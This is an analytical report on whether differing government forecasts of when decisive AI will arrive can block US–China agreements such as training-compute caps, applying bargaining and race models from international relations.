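# Mismatched beliefs about AI timelines between states as an obstacle to agreement

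## The question and the terms it needs

Proposals for international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask rival states to accept the same limits. Those states may disagree about when AI will shift the balance of power between them, and some of their officials may doubt that it ever will. Analysts at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, write that states "disagree radically" on how important and strategic AI will be. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The question is whether a mismatch between two governments' timelines can by itself prevent an agreement that both would otherwise want.

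One limit under discussion is a cap on training compute, the computing power used to build a single AI system. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines such a cap for a treaty between the NATO states and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a stricter draft, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI far beyond human ability. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, presents a milder idea, a shared threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, together with tests before deployment.

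Suppose two governments are considering Finke's cap. One expects AI that would bring lasting dominance within about four years, and the other expects nothing of the kind for thirty years, if at all. The first thinks the cap would settle the main contest of the decade, while the second sees it as a burden on an ordinary industry. Either view could lead a government to sign or to refuse. The first might sign because it fears losing, or refuse because it expects to win. The second might sign because the burden seems small, or refuse because it sees no danger that would justify even a small burden.

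Formal work on AI agreements has tended to set mismatched beliefs aside. Finke assumes that the signatories hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits of AI and fear it about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of a moratorium, treats the cost of a misaligned superintelligence as an objective quantity and leaves differing beliefs about it to future work. These simplifications are sensible for the problems each work addresses, but they exclude the disagreement between states that this report is about.

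### Three levels of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A single system might, for instance, draft contracts, write software and keep accounts about as well as people trained in each. Definitions vary considerably. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each use their own definition, because the editors did not ask for a common one.

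Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, such as one that could do better design work than any engineering firm and plan better than any general staff. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the RAND volume, calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition, because nobody can describe in advance what such a system would do.

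The word has also acquired an official American meaning that has nothing to do with ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of September 29, 2026 that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). This is why the talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold that month have two names. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American version and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. A recent American document that mentions super intelligence may therefore concern only an ordinary AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot.

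Decisive AI is AI that could give the state holding it a large and lasting advantage over its rivals. One example is a system that would let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, lists four powers that advocates of AGI have attributed to it: attacks that other states cannot defend against, defences that hold even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's political system through information.

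Popular definitions of AGI often include this advantage. The Wire China, a magazine, says AGI is commonly defined as the point at which AI matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever gets there first. But either could occur without the other. AGI might not bring dominance because, as CNAS points out, a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. And a narrower system that was superb at breaking into military networks but mediocre at everything else might prove decisive before anyone built AGI.

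### Timelines, and four ways to disagree about them

People usually state a timeline as a year, but a full timeline is a spread of probabilities over many years, with some probability left for "never". Two governments can name the same year and still disagree sharply because their spreads differ. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Chance that decisive AI has arrived by the end of | Government A | Government B |
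|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 30% | 5% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 60% | 90% |

Government A and Government B would both answer 2040 if asked for a single date for decisive AI. But A thinks it will come soon or perhaps not at all, while B is nearly certain it will come, but later. A therefore sees six times as much risk as B during a treaty that expires at the end of 2031, whereas B sees more risk during a permanent treaty. Which government has the "shorter" timeline depends on how long the agreement would last.

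Two governments' timelines can differ because one has private information, meaning facts that the other cannot check, such as the test results of an unreleased model. They can also differ because the governments have different priors, the beliefs they held before they saw the evidence, and so read the same test results differently. Several participants in discussions that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised noted that expert forecasts for AGI had shortened over time, and the participants' own estimates varied widely. Some of the mismatch between two governments may exist only because one revised its estimate more recently than the other.

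People arguing about AI timelines often conflate four disagreements: when advanced AI will arrive, how fast things will change after that, who is ahead, and whether there is any decisive point at all.

The RAND volume contains forecasts made in 2025 that differ widely. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed a window of 15 to 30 years. These forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Brundage's covers only digital work, not robots, whereas Mueller's AGI must be able to improve itself and Kreps's must reason and plan on its own across many domains. Two governments could likewise give dates decades apart while forecasting different things.

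Two governments could agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about how quickly its effects will follow. Mueller assumes that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to adopt it widely. He contrasts this with the enthusiasts' view that explosive growth and transformed military power would soon follow. A government that takes the slower view can accept coming second, because it expects to have time to catch up.

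Who will be ahead is a separate question. Finke estimates that the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's best. Participants in the conference behind Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) judged that the United States leads in frontier models, computing infrastructure and investment but lags in diffusion and adoption. Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders would be content to let Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to put it to better use. Both sides could therefore believe they are winning without being wrong about the facts, if they judge the lead by different measures.

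Finally, governments may disagree about whether any decisive point exists. Leopold Aschenbrenner asserts in *the free world must prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Fearon doubts this, because a state with well-protected nuclear weapons would remain too dangerous to invade. According to the US policy journal American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology much like electricity, whose benefits go to those who apply it widely.

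These disagreements interact. A seven-month lead matters a great deal if progress after AGI takes weeks, but not much if adoption takes a decade. Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on how soon AGI or superintelligence arrives, so a government that shared his view could accept Brundage's date without changing its negotiating position much. An official who says that AGI is "far off" may be forecasting the technology's arrival or judging that it will not upset the military balance, and better forecasting could correct only the forecast.

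### What a state will accept

A state's reservation value is the least it will accept in a deal, which depends on what it expects to get without one. A homeowner with a firm offer of $300,000 will not sell to anyone else for less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices in AI chips that could help enforce treaties, applies the same reasoning to AI. It concludes that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning a race to advanced AI might gain by joining an agreement, given plausible values for the prize and for the risk of catastrophe.

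Suppose, for illustration, that an equal agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth 2, and losing is worth 0. Suppose also that the race carries a 30 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both states with nothing. If the leader thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 from racing and rejects an equal agreement. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent instead, it expects 0.96 and signs.

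The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. If the homeowner wants at least $300,000 and a buyer will pay up to $320,000, any price in between suits both. In the AI example with the 30 percent risk, the trailing state expects 0.7 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.28 from the race. The agreement is worth 2 in total, so both states gain from any division that gives the leader between 1.12 and 1.72, as long as the trailing state has something to concede. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such a range exists under very broad conditions, even between states close to war, so a failure to agree needs explaining.

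A government's AI timeline affects how it values having no deal. A government that expects decisive AI while the treaty is in force must weigh the benefits of winning the race and the dangers of racing. One that expects it in thirty years will give both far less weight, and may care more about how the cap affects its software companies next year.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that mismatched timelines can stop two governments from signing limits they would have signed if they had held the same timeline and nothing else had changed. It implies that talks should become easier as their estimates converge, even without new inspections or concessions. The exception is that if both governments came to expect decisive AI only in the distant future, they might lose interest in limits.

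A rival explanation is that agreements fail because neither side can trust or check the other's promises. In political science, a commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal but one would later gain by breaking it and cannot prove that it won't. Powell (2006) suggests that such problems may complement information problems and may also be a main cause of conflict in their own right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which countries recognise a common danger and agree to restrict training runs, but still need verification to hold each other to the agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, consider AI an especially hard case because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets.

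The other rival explanation is conflict of interest. Two governments could share a forecast and trust each other's inspectors but still want different things. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) records differences between American and Chinese policy statements on the role of the United Nations and the values that AI rules should reflect. A leader that expects to win may also prefer winning to an equal deal, as in the example above, where the deal fails even though nobody disputes the odds.

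Mismatched beliefs, distrust and conflicting interests can be told apart by asking what would happen if both governments suddenly had the same AI timeline. If mismatched beliefs were the obstacle, they could now sign an agreement. If distrust were the obstacle, they would still need inspectors, and if their interests conflicted, one side would have to offer the other more.

These obstacles will be harder to separate in real cases, because beliefs about AI also affect trust and interests. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states have a strategic motive to race to superintelligence only if the technology offers a decisive military advantage and they know that it does. A government that comes to believe in this advantage gains a reason to race and, once it has signed a treaty, a stronger temptation to cheat. An apparent conflict of interest or lack of trust may therefore stem from a disputed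 forecast. The reverse also happens, when a government dislikes a treaty for commercial reasons and justifies its opposition by saying that the danger is remote.

### Evidence of what a government believes

Testing the hypothesis requires knowing what governments expect, whether or not they are right. Mueller argues that for deterrence, decision-makers' beliefs about the rate of progress towards AGI matter more than the actual rate, and the same should hold for negotiation. Ideally, each government would publish a probability for each date AGI might arrive. Short of that, there are four kinds of evidence, which can be roughly ranked from most to least direct.

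| Evidence | What it would look like | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A stated date | An official forecast that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 | The government may choose the date for effect |
| A planning assumption | A defence plan for a world with AGI in 2032 | Planners also prepare for events they think unlikely |
| Money spent | Public funds for a national AGI project | The same spending fits many timelines |
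| A remark by one official | A minister's comment that AGI is close | The speaker may not represent the government |

The order reflects how closely each kind of evidence bears on a date. A ranking by sincerity would differ, because spending is harder to fake than a forecast.

Costly policies are particularly easy to read too much into. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI only after the release of ChatGPT the following month. So the controls alone would be poor evidence that the government already expected AGI soon. But the article also links the controls to several advisers, one of whom had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, so some of the people behind the policy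 may have held that view earlier than their colleagues.

Remarks are easier to find. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries, focusing on advanced AI such as AGI. It helps show which ideas circulate among people close to those in power. Most statements by individual officials still belong in the bottom row of the table, and a scientist's forecast belongs in the table only once a government adopts it.

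## How private information can make talks fail

A state can use its official forecast of when AI will transform military power to gain an advantage in negotiations. A rival that suspects this may ignore the forecast even when it is honest and correct. Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war explains how private information can prevent a deal that both sides want, and the same reasoning applies to talks about AI.

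### War as a costly lottery

War harms the winner as well as the loser, so both states would have done better to adopt at the start whatever settlement the war eventually produces. Fearon asks what stops them from doing so.

In his model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as a stretch of territory. A's share is x, a number between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p and B takes everything with probability 1 − p. War has a cost of cA for A and cB for B, measured in the same units as the territory. The expected value of war is therefore p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B.

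A prefers any share above p − cA to war. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, so A's share x must be below p + cB. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the combined cost of the war, cA + cB, so whenever that cost is positive, there are deals both sides prefer to fighting.

Fearon illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither will take less than $30 in a deal, but both would rather accept any split that gives each state at least $31 than fight.

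The result depends on three assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the states estimate it differently. Neither state can enjoy gambling for its own sake. The prize must also be divisible, which Fearon thinks is usually true in principle because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. States negotiating over AI could similarly trade computing allowances for access to chips or markets.

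### Why ignorance is not enough

If each state in the $100 example feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon looks for the cause of this mistaken optimism, asking how two rational governments could both hold it. He assumes that rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate, which rules out different priors. Conflicting estimates must then come from private information, such as military secrets.

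A government with secrets knows that its rival has secrets too, and that its own estimate is therefore unreliable. Both would gain by pooling what they know, because with a shared estimate they could identify the deals that both prefer to war. Private information explains a failed negotiation only if something also prevents the two sides from sharing it truthfully.

Each state wants a favourable deal, not just any deal, and this keeps them from sharing their private information. Fearon shows this with a version of the model in which A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights. A does not know how much war would harm B. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts, but makes war more likely. If the harm to A from war would be low enough, A's best demand carries some risk of war.

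Now suppose B can first announce how willing it is to fight, and making the announcement does not itself help or hurt B. If some announcement led A to demand less, B would make it whether or not it was true, so A has no reason to respond to it. Fearon proves that, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand as before and the risk of war does not change.

A state can show its strength or resolve more convincingly by doing something burdensome or risky, such as mobilising troops, building weapons or making a public commitment that its leaders would suffer for breaking. Such actions are informative only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take them. But many actions drastic enough to convince a rival, such as mobilisation, also make war more likely.

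The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how hard it can be for a state to reveal its strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. As Fearon points out, Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and explaining in detail how it planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

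Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that secret capabilities often make talks fail. If they did, leaders who met unexpected firmness from a rival should have concluded that the rival was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of a rival's determination. Governments may instead disagree about relative strength because some analyse the same complicated facts better than others. Secret capabilities might matter more with AI, because a laboratory's unreleased models are easier to hide than an army, but this is conjecture.

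### A leader, a follower and a secret

In a hypothetical negotiation over AI, a leader and a follower have 100 units of future wealth and influence to divide. Without a deal they race, and each loses 10 units by racing. If decisive AI arrives within ten years, the leader gets 90 of the 100 and the follower gets 10. If it doesn't, they split the 100 evenly.

The leader knows from test results of its unreleased models whether the chance of decisive AI in that period is 0.8 or 0.2. If it is 0.8, the leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 72. If it is 0.2, the expected payoff is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 48.

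| Chance of decisive AI within ten years | Leader's value without a deal | Follower's value without a deal | Leader's share in deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |

Racing wastes 20 units whichever chance is correct, so some deal would always leave both states better off. But the ranges in the last column do not overlap, and the follower has to choose an offer without knowing which range applies.

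Suppose the follower thinks the chance of decisive AI is 0.8 with probability 40 percent and 0.2 with probability 60 percent. It can make one final offer, and the leader accepts if indifferent. Offering 72 always secures a deal and leaves the follower with 28. Offering 48 secures a deal only if the chance is 0.2. The follower then keeps 52 with probability 60 percent and otherwise ends up in a race worth 8 to it, for an average of 0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 8 = 34.4. Any offer between 48 and 72 gives up more than 48 without winning over a leader that needs 72. So the follower does best by offering 48, and talks fail 40 percent of the time.

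The two states' timelines differ in this example. The follower's overall estimate of the chance is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Talks fail when the leader's estimate is higher, at 0.8, and succeed when it is lower, at 0.2. If the follower could verify that the chance was 0.8, it would offer 72 and keep 28 instead of the 8 it gets from racing.

The leader cannot solve this by announcing that decisive AI is probably near. If the follower believed the announcement and offered 72, a leader that knew the chance was only 0.2 would make the same claim and gain 24 units. The follower therefore has to discount the claim even when it is true.

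The talks can still succeed. A follower that put more than about 55 percent on the higher chance would do better to offer 72. And if each state lost more than 18 units by racing, instead of 10, the follower would do better to make an offer that the leader would accept in either case, even though the leader's timeline stayed secret.

The outcome also depends on who makes the offer. If the leader demanded 77 regardless of what it knew, the follower would learn nothing from the demand and would expect 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 32 = 22.4 from refusing. It could accept and keep 23, which is slightly more.

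### Overstating and understating progress

The leader in the example gains by overstating how close it is to decisive AI, because a follower that believed the claim would concede more. A follower with secrets of its own would instead want the leader to think decisive AI was distant, since a distant date raises the follower's no-deal value from 8 to 32. Two governments could therefore privately hold the same timeline but state very different ones in public, and an observer who had only their speeches would mistake a bargaining tactic for a disagreement about the technology.

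A state's claims about its own progress follow a different pattern, since a state that is behind may also want to look strong. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) discusses the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev, who declared in October 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to the paper, Soviet leaders wanted the United States to believe it was hopelessly behind and give way. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles faster. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

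Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after Washington knew it was ahead. Khrushchev's bluff may explain why the United States hurried at first, but not why its programme grew so large.

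Other states gain by understating their progress. A state may fear that news of a breakthrough would bring sanctions, provoke an attack or spur its rivals to race. South Africa secretly pursued nuclear weapons from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had made five more by 1990, without prompting its rivals to start programmes of their own. A state that hopes to surprise an enemy also has a reason to look weaker than it is, as Japan did in 1904.

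The Soviet Union did the opposite with its first satellite, Sputnik I, which it launched publicly in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority because Washington underestimated Soviet progress. After Sputnik he made it urgent, and the United States launched a satellite within four months.

A leading AI state would have to weigh advertising its progress to win concessions against hiding it to keep its rival complacent. It could back up its claims with test results from an unreleased model. These might settle an argument about timelines, but showing them could reveal which research methods work. A trusted expert body might be able to confirm the results without revealing the methods.

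### When disclosure makes a race more dangerous

In Fearon's account, honest disclosure helps because it lets both sides see which deals they would both prefer to war. But if the states are racing with no deal in prospect, disclosure can increase the danger.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

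The authors compared what happens when no team knows any team's capability, when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity e and maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

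In this model, a race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, is never less safe than one in which teams know more. When enmity is high and capability matters a lot, it is more dangerous for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only when its rivals are also weak. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, full information is safer than private information.

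Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model of two states, state 1 wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant, k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 leads by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 88 percent of the time when m is 10.

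Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects here. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. States that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. Which effect dominates depends on decisiveness, m. When m is low, a little extra speed adds too little to a state's chance of winning to justify the risk. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

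Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that anticipate rapid research progress to regard the race as more decisive. A government with a short AI timeline would then be more willing to sacrifice safety than one with a long timeline. Their model assumes that both states know how decisive the race is. They mention that without this knowledge, a state that thinks its rival considers the race decisive might cut corners on safety even if it disagrees. This gives a sceptical government a reason to race.

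The states in both models choose how safely to race but cannot sign a treaty, so the results apply only to a race without a deal. If disclosure makes that race more dangerous for both states, it also increases what they could gain by agreeing to stop.

### When beliefs match and the deal still fails

Even if states shared all their information, they would still face the commitment problem. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. Each decides whether to accelerate its AGI programme by giving less attention to safety. If reaching AGI first is worth more than the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. They can end up in a race that neither can leave without losing out, although both would gain by slowing down together.

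The difficulty grows when an agreement has to survive a shift in the balance of power. Fearon analyses a state whose rival is about to become much stronger. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 a year forever and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, making the total worth 10. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 10 percent chance from next year. War would reduce its payoff by 0.5.

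Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to the declining state. To keep the peace, the rising state could offer it the entire prize this year, but from next year the rising state would use its new strength to demand all but 0.05 of the prize annually. Peace is therefore worth only 1.45 in total to the declining state, so it fights. The rising state would willingly promise to demand less in later years, but nobody could enforce that promise.

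Neither state in this example has any secrets, and both know exactly how power will shift. Fearon notes that preventive war occurs partly because the two sides agree about that shift. This complicates the idea that converging timelines make agreement easier. If Washington and Beijing both came to expect decisive AI in five years, the state that expected to lose the race would have more reason to fear any deal that left its rival's programme intact.

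Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategic assets share a mechanism in which a large and rapid shift in power can cause bargaining to break down. He also argues that private information often explains prolonged conflicts poorly. The same doubt could apply to AI talks that stay deadlocked for years, since each side would have many chances to learn from the other's offers and refusals.

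Talks may still succeed if states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the disputed prize. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that in a model without private information, power shifts never lead to war when states can do this. Chadefaux's examples of such bargains include demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes. A cap on training compute would be similar, because it would limit the power shift itself. States would still need to detect a breach in time to respond.

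*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly a follower could catch up with a leader by secretly breaking a pause on AI research. The follower starts six months behind. During the pause, both continue to accumulate computing power, which doubles every six months, while the gap in AI ability stays the same. If the follower secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. The longer the pause has lasted, the less time it would need, because it would have more chips to work with.

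Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered and 1.0 for an open race. A breach yields 3.2 if it isn't discovered in time and 1.0 if it is, so a country will comply if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent. Monitoring costs money, and a country will pay no more for it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed price, that buys at most 0.0556 discoveries a month on average, or about one every 18 months.

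| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Monitoring that both countries are willing to pay for can deter a breach only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. After month 18.9 the follower needs less time than that, and the monitoring required to deter a breach costs more than cooperation is worth. Until then, cooperation is possible but not assured. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because neither country gains by holding back if it expects the other to race.

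The date is an illustration, and Gan does not forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan's values for how much countries care about survival and control are not based on evidence. Halving the price of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but remains six months behind, cooperation is never supportable at the original price. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and verifying that they do, postpones the date to month 25.5.

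In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a strategic defeat. In Gan's main example, the leader would still reach the final AI milestone first even if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months to restart. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less to fear from a breach than the example implies.

The governments in the model have matching beliefs, but its results suggest another way real governments could disagree. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation could be sustained only through month 10.9. Two governments with different forecasts of compute growth could therefore sign the same pause but disagree about how long it could last. A government expecting compute to double every three months would have reason to prepare for the pause's collapse eight months earlier than one expecting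 it to double every six.

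## How openly different estimates shrink or widen the range of deals

Two governments could share everything they know about AI and still disagree about when decisive AI will arrive. One might expect progress to continue at its recent pace while the other expects it to stall. Inspections and shared test results would not resolve this disagreement, because neither side would have anything left to reveal.

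Fearon describes when such a disagreement can rule out a deal. Suppose state A thinks it would win a war with probability p, and state B thinks that B would win with probability r. If p and r add up to more than one, at least one state is too optimistic, and the bargaining range shrinks. The range disappears when the sum exceeds one by more than the two states' combined cost of war.

In the example of two states dividing $100, war costs each of them $20. If each puts its own chance of victory at 65 percent, each values war at $45, and they can still split the money evenly. If each puts it at 75 percent, each values war at $55, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Pessimism widens the range of deals. If each state puts its chance of victory at only 40 percent, each values war at $20, and they have more possible deals than two states with accurate estimates.

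### Whether rational governments can disagree openly

Fearon assumes, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, that rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate. Under this assumption, private information is the only fully rational reason for both sides to expect to win, although nationalist feeling or different readings of complicated facts could have the same effect.

In 1976 Robert Aumann, another game theorist, took this further by proving that rational people who share a prior cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal. Suppose a forecaster in Washington puts the chance of decisive AI within ten years at 60 percent, and an equally competent and honest forecaster in Beijing puts it at 20 percent. Each should suspect that the other has seen something important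 and revise their own estimate, and if they keep exchanging estimates, the gap should close.

Fearon attributes analysts' disagreement over shared facts to bounded rationality, a limited ability to handle complicated problems. He finds this entirely plausible but excludes it from his theory, which covers only fully rational states. Forecasts of decisive AI seem especially prone to such disagreement, since nobody has seen such a technology arrive and analysts can extrapolate from the same trend in several ways.

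In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) model two rational nations that start with different priors about which of them would win a war fought to the end. This disagreement is one of the basic causes of war in the model. The nations bargain as they fight, and the course of the war depends partly on chance. A later dispute is less likely to lead to fighting if the previous war was long, possibly because a long war gives both sides more shared evidence about their relative strength.

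Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that different priors explain very little. In their view, saying that nations fight because they have different priors is much like saying they fight because they like to. If the difference comes from education, culture or experience, it is a difference in information, which a model with a common prior can include.

They also showed that the same news does not always bring two countries' beliefs closer, even if the countries share a common prior. In their example, there are six equally likely situations, and country A would win a war in situations 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. A's information leaves 2, 5 and 6 possible, while B's leaves 2, 3 and 5, so both give A a one-in-three chance of winning. Then both learn that the situation is not 3. A had already ruled out 3, so its estimate doesn't change, but B is left with only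 2 and 5 and raises its estimate to one half.

Smith and Stam replied in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006) that different priors are a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle a disagreement during a war. In AI talks, whether exchanging evidence would bring the two governments closer depends on why their timelines differ. If they have different information, a full exchange should work, although Fey and Ramsay's example shows that a partial one could widen the gap. If they have different priors, they could exchange everything and still disagree.

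Observers cannot tell from a public disagreement alone which of these is the cause. Aumann's result applies only when each side knows what the other really believes, and a government may doubt that its rival's official forecast is sincere.

### Whether optimism on both sides can cause a breakdown

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) made the stronger claim that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states with a common prior. They illustrated this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, whoever rolled higher wins 1 from the other, and each also pays a small fee. If either declines, neither pays anything.

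Naive versions of Alice and Bob would each play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice can work out that Bob will not play with a 3 or less, so with a 4 she can at best tie and should decline. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s, and now a 5 can at best tie. Eventually only a 6 is left, and two players with 6s would pay the fee just to tie, so neither ever plays, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the same holds for war if four conditions are met: war is costly, both states must choose to fight, either can obtain a settlement instead, and both know when war is about to begin. If war did break out under these conditions, then, averaged over all the situations in which it happens, each state's chance of winning would have to be at least its share of a settlement plus its cost of fighting. The two states' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their settlement shares, so 1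 would have to be at least as large as 1 plus the two states' costs of war, which is impossible.

The proof still holds under some kinds of flawed reasoning, such as leaders ignoring bad news. But Fey and Ramsay say the common prior is critical to it, and they accept that some pairs of different priors could produce war. They also prove that any game with different priors is equivalent to one where the players share a prior but process information imperfectly. They prefer to describe the problem as imperfect processing, but call the choice largely a matter of taste.

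So the two camps differ less about AI timelines than they seem to. Suppose Alice and Bob must decide whether to play before rolling their dice, and each is convinced that their own die is weighted towards six. Alice learns from Bob's willingness to play only that he has a different theory about the dice, so she has no reason to back out. Governments with different theories of AI progress could be in the same position.

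Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, challenged the theorem on different grounds. They argued that it rests on two implausible assumptions, and that if either is relaxed, enough optimism can lead to war. They pointed to established models in which optimism leads to war through costly signals or a trade-off between risk and return. The follower in the previous section faced this trade-off when it offered 48 units, knowing that the leader might refuse.

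Fey and Ramsay respond to examples of this kind by arguing that the side making the offer learns from the refusal. It would then prefer to settle, but the rules of the game don't allow it to make another offer. They therefore attribute the war to those rules, not to optimism on both sides. They expect that countries with a "hot line" would use it to avoid the war.

The theorem's conditions fit AI treaties poorly in one important respect. Under the theorem, either state can secure a settlement by choosing it, so war requires both states to be willing. A treaty capping training compute requires both governments to sign, so one optimistic government may be enough to cause a race.

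### Waiting for the evidence

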